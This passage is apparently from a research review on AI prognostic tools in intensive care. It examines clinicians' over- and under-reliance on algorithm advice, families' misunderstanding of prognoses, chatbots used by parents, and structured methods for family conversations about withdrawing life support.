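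The reassurance about accuracy may explain part of the preference, since Bruun and colleagues mention no similar reassurance for the group that heard from a "colleague". Despite the extra weight, the groups' mean final estimates were almost identical, at 69.19% and 69.20%. Both results are possible because weight of advice does not depend on the size of the disagreement. A doctor who moves one point towards advice two points away scores 0.5, as does one who moves 20 points towards advice 40 points away.

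The paper also has two errors. It prints the formula with an absolute value in the denominator, which would give the woman's physician a negative weight for moving down towards lower advice. More seriously, it describes the advice as the chance of death in one passage and the chance of survival in another, although participants estimated the chance of survival. If clinicians had been given the chance of death while estimating survival, the weights would be meaningless. The reference to death is probably only a wording error, because the advice averaged 76% and the participants' estimates rose towards it, from about 65% to 69%.

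Hospice staff predicting two-week survival are also in a quite different position from ICU clinicians. They had no treatment to stop and did not have to say what they would do with the estimate. Bruun and colleagues acknowledge that the clinical importance of the difference is unclear.

### When the advice is wrong

Studies that plant errors in an algorithm's advice are easy to over-interpret, even though they seem to test trust more directly. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor working alone is right in 80. A doctor who always follows the model will make ten mistakes that look like blind obedience, but she would have made twenty alone. To establish over-reliance, researchers need to show that clinicians did worse than they would have alone, or that they followed errors they could have spotted.

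*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews in detail the best-known experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious each of 50 mammograms looked, after being shown a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied total for the 40 cases |
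|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The middle column is alarming, and experience only partly protected the radiologists. But the last column, which follows from the other two, shows that the less experienced readers would have done better by trusting the system more, since copying every suggestion would have scored 70%. Their main difficulty was telling right suggestions from wrong ones. They followed many of the wrong ones and overruled about a fifth of the right ones.

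The experiment also compares reading with right suggestions to reading with wrong ones, but does not compare either to reading without suggestions. Sánchez adds that a system in clinical use would make far fewer than 12 errors in 40, and that the radiologists knew no patient would be harmed.

A smaller study did include unaided reading. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them, which means they made more errors of omission. The researchers had deliberately filled the set with AI errors, so the study doesn't show how many more cancers readers would miss with AI prompts in ordinary screening. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, describes a similar result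 among 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice helped them a great deal, but incorrect advice lowered their accuracy below its starting level.

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians on a task closer to intensive care. They asked American hospital clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases. Unaided, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. When the researchers added an explanation showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy was still about 9 points below the unaided level.

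*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports that showing physicians a language model's written reasoning, which might seem easier to check than a highlighted X-ray, did not reduce the effect of its biased answers. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers counted answers that stayed the same together with answers that got worse, and a doctor who keeps her diagnosis after bad advice may have done the right thing. The estimate was also very imprecise, with an odds ratio of 54 and a confidence interval from 7 to nearly 7,000.

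*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, is more informative. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

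| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases with no planted errors. If performance on those cases was unaffected, the loss on the three with errors was about twice as large, or roughly 28 points on the reasoning score. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice was probably even larger.

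The physicians had good reason to be careful, but the errors still misled them. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it shows that doctors did worse with bad advice than with good advice, but not that they would have done better on their own. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with ChatGPT-5.1, used similar planted errors and found that accuracy warnings raised scores by 7.6 points, so at least some of the harm is avoidable.

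Trusting bad advice too much may not be specific to machines. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed physicians chest X-rays with advice written by human experts, some of it inaccurate, and labelled part of it as coming from an AI system. Sánchez describes an experiment of this kind in which the same wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. If this also holds for prognosis, a senior colleague who confidently but wrongly says that a patient will never wake may be about as dangerous as a faulty model.

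### Doctors who overrule the software

Other studies show doctors making too little use of advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, also in Sánchez's review, 50 American physicians worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors using GPT-4 may have asked it the wrong questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

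Intensive care physicians have shown even more independence. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, simulated an ICU room with a mannequin, working monitors, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each assessed six patients with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. They then saw a dose recommendation, supposedly from an AI system, and could revise their own. Finally, they said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation.

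Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme underdoses or overdoses. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion are included. The abstract reports the 92% as rejections. They also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Out of 228 recommendations, they let through about 13 unsafe ones and blocked about 44 safe ones. Some of those 44 refusals may have been reasonable, since a safe recommendation is not necessarily the best one, but the physicians showed little deference to the recommendations overall.

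However, a doctor could reject an absurd dose and still be influenced by it. The physicians changed their own prescriptions in 46% of the cases after seeing the advice, and the weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. The woman's physician might likewise say that 6% is obviously too low and, without noticing, start telling the daughter 14%.

The eye-tracking results are also less reassuring than the headline finding. Physicians looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more at its explanations or go back to the patient's chart or monitor. They seem to have recognised bad doses because they knew what doses are normal. The errors were also easy to recognise. The companion paper *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports 93% agreement with the safe and unsafe ratings among other doctors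 who piloted the cases.

Real models make subtler suggestions. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) used the AI Clinician, a treatment model for sepsis, and asked 24 ICU clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients. The researchers chose cases where the model disagreed with what most doctors had done. Clinicians matched the model's recommendation in about 42% of decisions when they could see it, compared with 33% when they could not.

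Seven of the 24 clinicians ignored the model throughout. Twelve did what the researchers call negotiating, for example by accepting the vasopressor but not the fluid, or accepting both but starting one later. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and the remaining two accepted at least part of every recommendation. So only a small minority behaved as the term "automation bias" suggests.

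But clinicians' decisions matched what most senior doctors chose 63% of the time without the model and only 50% with it, though the difference was not statistically significant. In the 36 decisions where clinicians with AI advice departed from the senior doctors' choice, they fully agreed with the model in only six. The advice seems to have unsettled them without persuading them to follow it. Nobody knows which choices were better for the patients.

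A newer experiment judged physicians' decisions against a standard. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues first tested a model on the records of 6,928 patients and found that it improved on doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 American critical care physicians six of those complex decisions. Physicians who received the model's plain recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time. They would have chosen it 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the recommendations. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice chose it 42.9% of the time.

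The researchers think poor advice helped because it made the physicians reconsider. If so, weight of advice misses an important effect, because a doctor can benefit from a recommendation while moving away from it. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a 2026 paper by some of the same researchers, notes that existing theories of AI-assisted decisions focus on how far people should rely on the advice. A surprising 6% might help the woman in the coma most by leading her physician to examine her again.

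### What clinicians say about prognostic tools

Clinicians who make these decisions are well aware that they could rely too much on algorithms. Coelho, O'Phelan and colleagues, in *Providers' Perceptions of AI Integration in Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, surveyed 38 people in neurocritical care in September 2025. About 65% believed that AI tools could help in discussions about withdrawing treatment or the goals of care. Some hoped for less variation between doctors (58%) and more accurate prognoses (45%). But 87% were concerned about over-reliance, 61% about biased algorithms and 58% about families' mistrust. In their written answers, they insisted that AI should support the decision and not determine it.

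That survey was small and published as a conference abstract, and residents made up as large a share of the respondents as attending physicians. People with the strongest views on AI may also have been the most likely to respond. Doctors who care for dying patients have expressed similar hopes and fears in research that Bruun and colleagues cite. They value prognostic models for confirming a prediction, correcting overoptimism or settling a disagreement, but such models may also make a doctor too certain.

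Opinions like these are weak evidence about behaviour. Parikh's oncologists revised their predictions but hardly changed their recommendations, and a questionnaire about trust in the algorithm could have missed either finding. In the 2023 sepsis study, explanations made clinicians rate the AI as more useful and say it gave them more confidence, but their treatment choices stayed about the same. The mismatch was reversed in the haematology study, where physicians tended to rate the model's biased answers poorly but often did no better after reading them.

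A doctor who worries about over-reliance may also be thinking of other doctors. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning how AI goes wrong, but planted errors still lowered their scores. Researchers would have to test the 87% with a wrong prognosis to find out whether they would resist it.

### Why decisions about life support may differ

No participant in these experiments had to decide whether to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. Any claim about over-reliance in that decision is therefore an inference from other tasks, and there are reasons both to expect over-reliance and to doubt it.

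The lack of feedback is probably the strongest reason to expect clinicians to trust predictions too much. Dratsch's radiologists learned to trust the system after ten correct suggestions. A radiologist who follows a wrong suggestion may later hear about the biopsy. In an ICU, deaths after treatment is withdrawn make wrong predictions look correct, so if trust grows with apparent success, it could grow for years whether or not the model is accurate.

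A prognosis is also hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. An intensivist can recognise a reckless vasopressor dose because she knows the usual range, but a 6% chance of waking looks as plausible to her as a 20% chance. The resistance that Festor and colleagues observed may therefore be a poor guide to how clinicians respond to subtle errors in prognosis. They would more easily notice a gross error, such as a prediction of certain death for a patient who is opening her eyes.

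The effect of irreversibility on over-reliance is less clear. A doctor who gives too much fluid can correct the dose an hour later, but usually can't undo stopping a ventilator. Irreversibility makes over-reliance more harmful but may also make it less common. Clinicians in the 2023 sepsis study were more willing to accept surprising advice for patients who seemed fairly stable than for those who were deteriorating. A doctor who is equally cautious about withdrawing treatment may want much more than a predicted outcome before she acts. But a team that sees continued treatment as cruel may not consider waiting the safe choice.

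*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) reports that automation bias is more common when people must decide quickly. The doctors in Festor's simulation were not under time pressure, which may be one reason they did so well. A doctor deciding in an emergency whether to put a patient on a ventilator has only minutes, and would probably be more prone to the bias than a team considering whether to withdraw treatment on the fifth day. If so, the risk is greater in decisions to withhold treatment, where a wrong prediction may be even harder to detect afterward.

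Bruun and colleagues point out that doctors seek advice partly to share responsibility for a decision. It is easier to tell a daughter that a model gives her mother a 6% chance than to tell her, "I don't think she will wake." A doctor who can't bear to say the second sentence could rely on the model for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Fear of blame might not restrain her much, because according to Sánchez, a clinician may be liable for rejecting a correct recommendation as well as for following a wrong one.

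A model could have more influence when a team disagrees than an average weight of 0.44 implies. Bruun and colleagues suggest that an algorithm could serve as an objective outside opinion in such cases. But if half the team thinks the woman has a 20% chance of waking and the other half thinks 5%, a model that predicts 6% may settle the disagreement in favour of the pessimists, who might be wrong.

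Withdrawal is usually a slower decision that involves several people, which ought to help. In Festor's simulation, physicians wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice and in 57% after seeing unsafe advice. Junior doctors asked much more often than senior ones. In a real ICU, those requests would often bring in someone who could catch the error. But colleagues can also spread a mistake. When the simulated nurse argued for an unsafe recommendation, two of the 38 physicians, both junior, changed their minds and accepted it.

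A second opinion is most useful when the second doctor makes her own estimate before seeing the model's. Suppose two physicians each think the woman has a 20% chance of waking, and both then see the model's estimate of 6%. If each gives it a weight of 0.44, both will arrive at about 14%. They may take their agreement as independent confirmation, although both lowered their estimates because of the same model and neither found anything new at the bedside.

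## What do families understand when they are given a prognosis?

The daughter of the woman in the coma has not yet heard any estimate. Suppose the physician accepts the model's figure and tells her that her mother has a 6% chance of waking. The daughter may think the physician really means about 15%, and may herself believe the chance is 40%.

Of the 34-point gap between the physician's estimate and the daughter's, nine points exist because she misunderstands what the physician thinks. The other 25 exist because she disagrees with what she believes the physician thinks. A clearer explanation might remove the nine points without changing the other 25.

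### Mishearing the doctor and disagreeing with her

White, Ernecoff and colleagues (2016), in *Prevalence of and Factors Related to Discordance About Prognosis*, measured both parts among 174 very ill patients, 99 physicians and 229 surrogates in four San Francisco ICUs. On a patient's fifth day on a ventilator, the physician estimated the patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay. Within an hour, and without seeing that estimate, each surrogate gave their own and guessed the physician's.

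In 122 of the 229 cases (53%), the physician's and surrogate's estimates differed by at least 20 percentage points. White and colleagues chose this threshold because earlier research suggested that people become much less willing to continue life support when the prognosis worsens by that much. The surrogate was more optimistic than the physician in 98 of these cases and more pessimistic in 24.

Of the 110 disagreements with complete data, 103 involved some misunderstanding, 72 involved some difference in belief, and 65 involved both. The figure of 103 probably overstates the role of misunderstanding, because a surrogate who guessed that the physician's estimate was 11% when the physician had written 10% counted as having misunderstood. One in five surrogates also reported that they had not yet had a conversation about prognosis, so some were guessing at an estimate they had never heard.

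The physicians predicted survival better than the surrogates did (AUC 0.83 against 0.74), though the surrogates still did far better than chance. Both figures are hard to interpret because some of the predictions may have been self-fulfilling, as 66 of the 75 patients who died had life support withdrawn.

The more hopeful person isn't always wrong, and doctors can be too hopeful as well. In a study of 264 surrogates and 54 physicians, both groups predicted fewer deaths than occurred (Douglas, Daly and Lipson, *Differences in Predictions for Survival and Expectations for Goals of Care*, 2017).

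Kiker, Rutz Voumard and colleagues' *Assessment of Discordance Between Physicians and Family Members Regarding Prognosis* (2021) is more relevant to the woman's daughter, because she faces a question about recovery as well as survival. The study covered 193 patients with severe brain injuries, including some who had had a cardiac arrest. Relatives and physicians estimated the chance that the patient would be able to interact, eat and bathe without help after six months. Their estimates differed by at least 20 percentage points in 61% of cases. The odds of such a disagreement were about 2.4 times as high for adult children as for spouses.

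In one study, physicians put the chance of independence at 33% on average, relatives thought the physicians would say 42%, and relatives' own estimate was 54%. Of the 21-point gap between physicians and relatives, about nine points came from misunderstanding and 12 from a difference in belief. The researchers didn't check which patients recovered, so the study doesn't show whose estimates were more accurate.

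Physicians may struggle to tell whether a relative has misunderstood the prognosis or disagrees with it. In Kiker's study, relatives who understood the prognosis poorly according to nurses were more likely to be wrong about the physician's view, while those who understood it poorly according to physicians were more likely to be more hopeful than they thought the physician was. Some physicians seem to have mistaken disagreement for misunderstanding, and a physician who does this may simply repeat the estimate.

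Surrogates also rate their understanding much higher than physicians rate it. In *Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Life-Sustaining Treatment Communication*, a survey from October 2025, 88% of surrogates called their understanding good or excellent, while 76% of physicians called surrogates' understanding fair or worse. Both figures reflect opinions rather than tests of what surrogates understood.

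Misplaced hope could affect how a patient dies. *A Multicenter Study of the Causes and Consequences of Optimistic Expectations* (White, Carson and colleagues, 2019) found that surrogates' optimism was associated with longer life support before death. This doesn't prove that optimism caused the longer treatment, because some families may have wanted the extra days whatever the patient's chances of survival. It also doesn't prove that the patients would have objected to the treatment.

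### Hope, knowledge of the patient, and doubt

White's team also interviewed surrogates, 71 of whom were more optimistic than the physician. The most common explanation, given by 34 of them, was a need to stay hopeful, either to protect themselves or because they thought hope would help the patient. Another 24 said the patient had strengths the physician didn't know about, and 19 gave religious reasons. Some gave more than one reason.

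One relative explained that "if I circle 50%, then it may come true". This person's answer was partly an act of loyalty to a sick father. Surveys may therefore exaggerate how much surrogates' expectations differ from the physician's, because a surrogate can write down an 80% chance of survival while privately expecting the patient to die.

Knowing the patient is sometimes a better reason to disagree with a prognosis. A daughter may know that her mother recovered from two earlier illnesses that nearly killed her, or that her mother was much frailer last month than the records suggest. Some of the more pessimistic surrogates cited that kind of frailty. But "she's a fighter" is not obviously evidence about whether an injured brain will recover, and the interviews can't show which of these beliefs had any predictive value.

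Surrogates also tend to be more optimistic when the prognosis is worse. Zier, Sottile and colleagues (2012), in *Surrogate Decision Makers’ Interpretation of Prognostic Information*, asked 80 surrogates at three San Francisco hospitals to mark on a probability scale what 16 prognostic statements meant. For "90% chance of surviving", the median answer was 90%. For "5% chance", it was 15%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 40%, so at least a quarter of the surrogates took the statement to mean a 40% chance or better.

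People who interpret "90%" correctly can presumably interpret "5%" too, so poor arithmetic probably doesn't explain this pattern. In interviews, fifteen surrogates whose answers followed it attributed it mainly to a need to be optimistic and to qualities in the patient that the physician didn't know about.

Some surrogates also said that physicians can never predict survival accurately. MDedge's *Surrogates' Emotions Influence Decisions Made for Critically Ill* reports that Zier and colleagues doubted this explained the results, because scepticism should push answers both above and below the stated figure. That argument isn't quite convincing for the 5% statement, since there is much more room for answers above 5% than below it. Responses to the 90% statement support it better. Surrogates who thought doctors were only guessing should have given a lower figure, yet at least three-quarters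 answered 90% or higher. Doubt could still help explain the results if people apply it only to bad news.

### Four ways to tell the daughter

Using numbers instead of vague words doesn't seem to reduce misunderstanding much. Lee Char, Evans and colleagues (2010), in *A Randomized Trial of Two Methods to Disclose Prognosis*, showed 169 surrogates a video of a doctor talking to the family of a fictional ICU patient. The researchers randomly assigned them to hear either that the patient had a "10% chance of surviving" or was "very unlikely" to survive.

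Surrogates who heard the prognosis as a number thought, on average, that the doctor put the chance at 17%, and put it at 22% themselves. Those who heard it in words gave average estimates of 16% for the doctor's view and 26% for their own. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. Given the size of the groups, using a number instead of words probably changed the average estimate of the doctor's view by no more than about 7 percentage points in either direction.

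According to Pallimed's *Randomized! Trial! of Prognotic Disclosure Methods!* (2010), a blog post about the trial, only half of the surrogates who heard "10%" said that the doctor believed the figure was 10%. About one in five surrogates were more optimistic than the doctor by over 20 percentage points. Those who trusted physicians less tended to disagree more with what they thought the doctor believed. The surrogates were watching a video about a patient they didn't know, so they might resist bad news about a family member even more.

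However, the format of a number can matter. Chapman, Litton and colleagues (2015) gave 141 ICU surrogates hypothetical cases and asked how risky each prognosis seemed (*The effect of prognostic data presentation format on perceived risk*). Frequencies such as "1 in 50" seemed riskier than equivalent percentages such as "2%". Describing a prognosis as a chance of death instead of survival also made it seem riskier when it was given in words, but made no significant difference when it was given in numbers.

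A prognosis may sound less serious when a doctor talks about other patients. Oppenheim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Intensivist Communication in a Simulated Setting on Interpretation of Prognosis*, recruited 302 close relatives of people with severe lung disease who needed oxygen at home. Each imagined that this person was in an ICU, asked what was most likely to happen, and watched a doctor give one of four answers. Doctors had given these answers in an earlier simulation, where they all expected the patient to die and thought they had conveyed the risk.

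Compared with relatives who were told directly that the patient would most likely not survive, those told that "many people like your father" do not survive thought the doctor was 10 points more hopeful. A long description of the patient's failing organs had the same effect. When the doctor talked instead about what the patient would want, relatives thought the doctor was 19 points more hopeful, and their own estimates of his chances were also 19 points higher.

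The relatives who heard about other patients or failing organs were about as confident that they had understood as those who got the direct answer. The difference between what relatives believed and what they thought the doctor believed was similar in all four groups. Plain language seems to reduce misunderstanding without changing how much relatives disagree with the doctor.

The table applies these results to the woman in the coma.

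| What the physician tells the daughter | Closest comparison that researchers have tested | Plausible but untested |
|---|---|---|
| "She has a 6% chance of waking" | "5% chance of surviving" had a median reading of 15% (Zier and colleagues) | She reads a chance of waking just as hopefully |
| "She has a 94% chance of not waking" | With numbers, naming death instead of survival made no significant difference (Chapman and colleagues) | The large number makes her less hopeful |
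| "Six in 100 people like her wake" | Risks seemed higher as frequencies than as percentages (Chapman and colleagues); talk of similar patients sounded more hopeful than a direct answer (Oppenheim and colleagues) | She pictures her mother among the six |
| "She is very unlikely to wake" | "Very unlikely" to survive and "10% chance" had similar effects (Lee Char and colleagues) | "She will very probably never wake" sounds worse |

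The third wording could have an effect the physician doesn't intend. If a frequency makes any event seem more likely, "six in 100 wake" could make waking seem more likely, while "94 in 100 never wake" could make it seem less likely. Chapman's experiment concerned the perceived risk of a bad prognosis, so it can't show whether this happens.

None of these experiments compared all four sentences, and none asked about waking from a coma. "Waking" is also more ambiguous than "surviving". The physician may mean that the woman would open her eyes and follow simple commands, while the daughter imagines her mother coming home. Even if the daughter understood the 6% figure perfectly, it would still mislead her if nobody explained which outcome it referred to.

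### When families get more information

Most surrogates want an estimate even if it may turn out to be wrong, according to *The One Thing Certain in the ICU Is Uncertainty*, a commentary on interviews with surrogates. Hearing an estimate in a meeting gives surrogates a better idea of what the doctor thinks, but it may not change what they believe themselves.

Vick, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Decision-Making Communication and Prognostic Misunderstanding in the ICU*, studied 137 recorded family meetings about patients who had spent at least ten days on a ventilator. Immediately before and after each meeting, surrogates and physicians estimated the patient's chance of surviving a year. They also guessed each other's answers. The table gives medians.

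| | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's estimate | 58% | 60% |
| Surrogate's guess at the physician's estimate | 75% | 70% |
| Surrogate's own estimate | 90% | 89.5% |
| Size of the surrogate's misunderstanding | 22 points | 15 points |

After the meeting, surrogates knew the physician's view somewhat better, but their own beliefs had hardly changed. 42% still misjudged the physician's estimate by at least 20 points. Physicians misjudged the surrogate's estimate by that much in 40% of cases, and the meeting didn't improve their guesses. The meetings took place during a trial of a web-based decision aid, which also failed to bring surrogates and clinicians into agreement about treatment goals (I.M. Matters, *Decision aid did not help surrogates, clinicians agree on treatment goals*, 2019).

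More meetings can also have drawbacks. *Effect of Palliative Care-Led Meetings for Families of Patients* (Carson, Cox and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial in four American medical ICUs with families of patients who had needed a ventilator for at least a week. Both groups of families received an information brochure. One group also had at least two structured meetings led by palliative care specialists, who offered information and emotional support, while the other had the ICU team's usual family meetings.

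The specialists' meetings didn't reduce anxiety or depression, and they may have increased symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Survival was similar in the two groups. The median hospital stay was 19 days with the extra meetings and 23 days without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Both groups were receiving information, so this doesn't show that honest information traumatises families. The trial tested additional meetings with specialists, whom the family may not have known. James Tulsky, one of the researchers, told Relias Media that interventions without continuing care need careful thought. Carson concluded, in a statement from the American Thoracic Society, that routine referral to palliative care didn't relieve families' distress any better than good communication by the ICU physicians.

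An earlier French trial had the opposite result. Doctors held a planned conference with relatives before the patient died and gave them a leaflet about bereavement. Three months after the death, 45% of these relatives had symptoms of post-traumatic stress, compared with 69% of those who received usual care, according to *Guiding intensive care physicians' communication and behavior towards bereaved relatives*. The French relatives were all bereaved, whereas many of Carson's families were living with months of uncertainty, so the same kind of conversation may have meant something different to each group.

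*Association of Surrogate Decision-making Interventions for Critically Ill Adults*, a meta-analysis of 13 trials, found no clear effect of such interventions on anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress. Hospitals therefore can't assume that families will feel better if they are given more prognostic information, though there are other good reasons to tell them the truth.

### When the number comes from a computer

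No surrogate in the experiments described here was told that a computer had produced the estimate. The experiments therefore can't show whether the daughter would give an estimate of 6% more weight if it came from a model than if it came from her mother's physician, or whether she would want to know that the physician had consulted a model at all. Many of the clinicians Coelho and colleagues surveyed worried that families would mistrust AI, but they were guessing how families would react.

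Some of the reasons surrogates gave White and colleagues would apply even more strongly to software. A daughter who thinks a physician can't know her mother's character after five days is unlikely to think a model can infer it from blood tests. Other surrogates thought physicians were pessimistic by temperament or had seen too many deaths. They might find a computer's estimate more believable, although a model trained on the outcomes of pessimistic doctors' decisions could make equally pessimistic predictions.

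A model also makes it more likely that the daughter will hear two numbers. *Shared Decision-Making for Patients with Stroke in Neurocritical Care*, a review of interview studies, reports that conflicting prognoses caused distress and frustration among 52 surrogates of patients with brain haemorrhages. Those conflicts were between people, but the daughter might be just as distressed if the physician's estimate were 20% and the model's 6%, or she might simply choose the number she preferred.

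Families can now get a prognosis without asking the hospital. Hunter, Thammasitboon and colleagues (2026) report in *Feasibility of a Large Language Model Chatbot to Support Parental Understanding* that more than 85% of parents with a child in intensive care describe persistent gaps in their information and often search online. Unlike a search engine, a chatbot can answer questions about a particular child.

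Hunter and colleagues gave 14 parents at a Texas children's hospital ten minutes alone with a chatbot based on GPT-4o and supplied with their child's recent notes, test results and medicines. The parents asked a median of six questions each, and even in this short, arranged session, 17% of all the questions were about prognosis.

The lead researcher and the child's clinician checked 1,225 of the chatbot's sentences. After a third physician settled their disagreements, they counted 99.3% as accurate and the eight errors as minor. This kind of check can catch a wrong drug or a misreported scan, but for a prognosis it mostly shows that the chatbot agreed with the clinicians, who may have been wrong.

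The parents liked the chatbot and typically rated their improvement in understanding at 5 out of 6, but nobody tested what they had understood. The study had no comparison group, and physicians could exclude families. Hunter and colleagues plan a trial with about 135 parents, and its main outcome is how willing parents are to recommend the chatbot. That seems a poor choice for questions about prognosis, because a parent might gladly recommend a chatbot that had given her false hope. They acknowledge that tests of knowledge and anxiety would strengthen the trial.

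Evidence about surrogates of adult patients is even thinner. *AI-Driven Information for Relatives of Patients with Malignant Middle Cerebral Artery Infarction*, which examined GPT-4o's answers about a severe type of stroke in April 2025, reports that no one had previously studied how relatives in intensive care use public chatbots. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of DeepSeek and healthcare professionals’ Q&A capabilities*, compared a chatbot's answers to 30 typical family questions with clinicians' answers, but the judges were volunteers playing the part of relatives. They could judge whether an answer sounded clear and kind, but their ratings don't show what a frightened relative would believe after reading it.

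These studies also don't show how many families come to the family meeting with a chatbot's prognosis, or what they do with it. That prognosis could be bleaker than the physician's, since GPT-5.3 wrongly predicted death for many of the survivors in the study by Kuo and colleagues. A daughter who pasted her mother's test results into a chatbot might therefore begin the meeting less hopeful than the physician, whereas families are usually more hopeful.

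Researchers could test much of this with the method Bruun and colleagues used on clinicians. They could show surrogates the same estimate, attributed at random to a physician, a model or both, and ask them what they think the physician believes, what they believe themselves and what they would choose.

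## Which ways of holding the conversation keep the patient's wishes central?

At some point the physician has to talk with the daughter of the woman in the coma. If the physician begins with "6%", the daughter may not know what the number measures, and the physician herself knows the patient mainly from a chart. Doctors have developed several structured methods for holding this conversation better. They have a lot in common, but they don't all introduce the prognosis at the same point.

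### The methods, step by step

The planned family meeting is the simplest. Before the daughter arrives, the doctors and nurses agree on what they expect to happen and who will lead, so that she doesn't hear two different prognoses. They meet her in a private room and say who they are. The doctor then gives information by a routine called ask-tell-ask:

1. Ask what the daughter already understands and how much she wants to know.
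2. Tell her the most important fact in one or two plain sentences, then stop talking.
3. Ask her to put it in her own words, for example by asking what she will tell her brother that evening.

A probability belongs in the second step, and only if the daughter has said she wants one. The routine has gone wrong when the doctor spends ten minutes describing the failing organs one by one and then asks, "Any questions?", because a stunned relative will often say no.

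Many meetings leave out much of what experts recommend. Vick and colleagues checked their 137 recorded meetings for 13 recommended behaviours, including explaining the purpose of the meeting, checking understanding and using the word "death". The typical meeting included six. Among the 78 surrogates who had misjudged the physician's estimate by at least 20 percentage points beforehand, each additional behaviour was associated with about 1.7 percentage points less misunderstanding afterwards. Across all the surrogates there was no clear association, so the behaviours may help mainly people whose estimates start far from the doctor's. *Palliative Care in Severe Neurotrauma Patients in the Intensive Care Unit* cites another study, in which ICU physicians missed opportunities to give information or support in 29% of family meetings.

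REMAP is a sequence for conversations in which the goal of treatment may have to change. The letters stand for five steps:

- Reframe: say that the situation has changed. "We hoped she would be waking by now, and she isn't."
- Expect emotion: respond to the daughter's grief before giving her more facts.
- Map: find out what matters to her mother.
- Align: repeat those values back and check them.
- Propose: suggest a plan that fits them.

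The doctor gives the prognosis in the first step, usually as a short summary in words, and can give the figure if the daughter asks. The doctor must learn what matters to the patient before proposing any treatment plan. A doctor who says "The tests are bad, so we suggest keeping her comfortable" has skipped from the first step to the last.

Physicians need some judgement when they expect a family to be emotional. If the daughter says, "But she squeezed my hand yesterday," a lecture on reflexes will probably not address what she is feeling. She may also be reporting something nobody has entered in the chart. A good physician acknowledges her hope, then examines the patient's hand.

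The Serious Illness Conversation Guide, from the Boston research centre Ariadne Labs, is closer to a script. The doctor asks permission to talk, asks what the person understands and wants to know, and shares the prognosis as a hope and a worry ("I hope she wakes, but I'm worried that she won't"). The doctor then asks about goals, fears, sources of strength, the abilities the patient can't imagine living without, and how much she would go through for the chance of more time. Finally, the doctor summarises, makes a recommendation, asks whether it sounds right, and records the conversation.

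The guide's questions are written for a patient who can speak, so the doctor has to reword them for a surrogate. For a patient's daughter, "How much would you be willing to go through?" becomes "What would your mother say if she could hear us?" A doctor who forgets to reword the questions will learn what the daughter wants for her mother, which may differ from what her mother would want.

Both REMAP and the guide put the prognosis before the questions about values. This order makes sense because a daughter needs some idea of what her mother is facing before she can say what her mother would accept. But hearing "6%" may change how she remembers her mother's wishes, perhaps leading her to believe that her mother would never have wanted this much treatment. A physician can reduce that risk by first asking what her mother is like and what she enjoys, then sharing the prognosis, and then asking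 about trade-offs.

A team led by the surgeon Margaret Schwarze designed Best Case/Worst Case for patients choosing whether to have major surgery. *Best Case/Worst Case* (Schwarze, Zelenski and colleagues, 2020) gives the method's essential elements as narrative descriptions of possible futures and a handwritten diagram of the choice between treatments. The doctor draws a vertical line for each treatment, with a star at the top for the best case, a box at the bottom for the worst, and an oval in between for the most likely. She describes what life would be like at each point. A long line means that the outcome is very uncertain.

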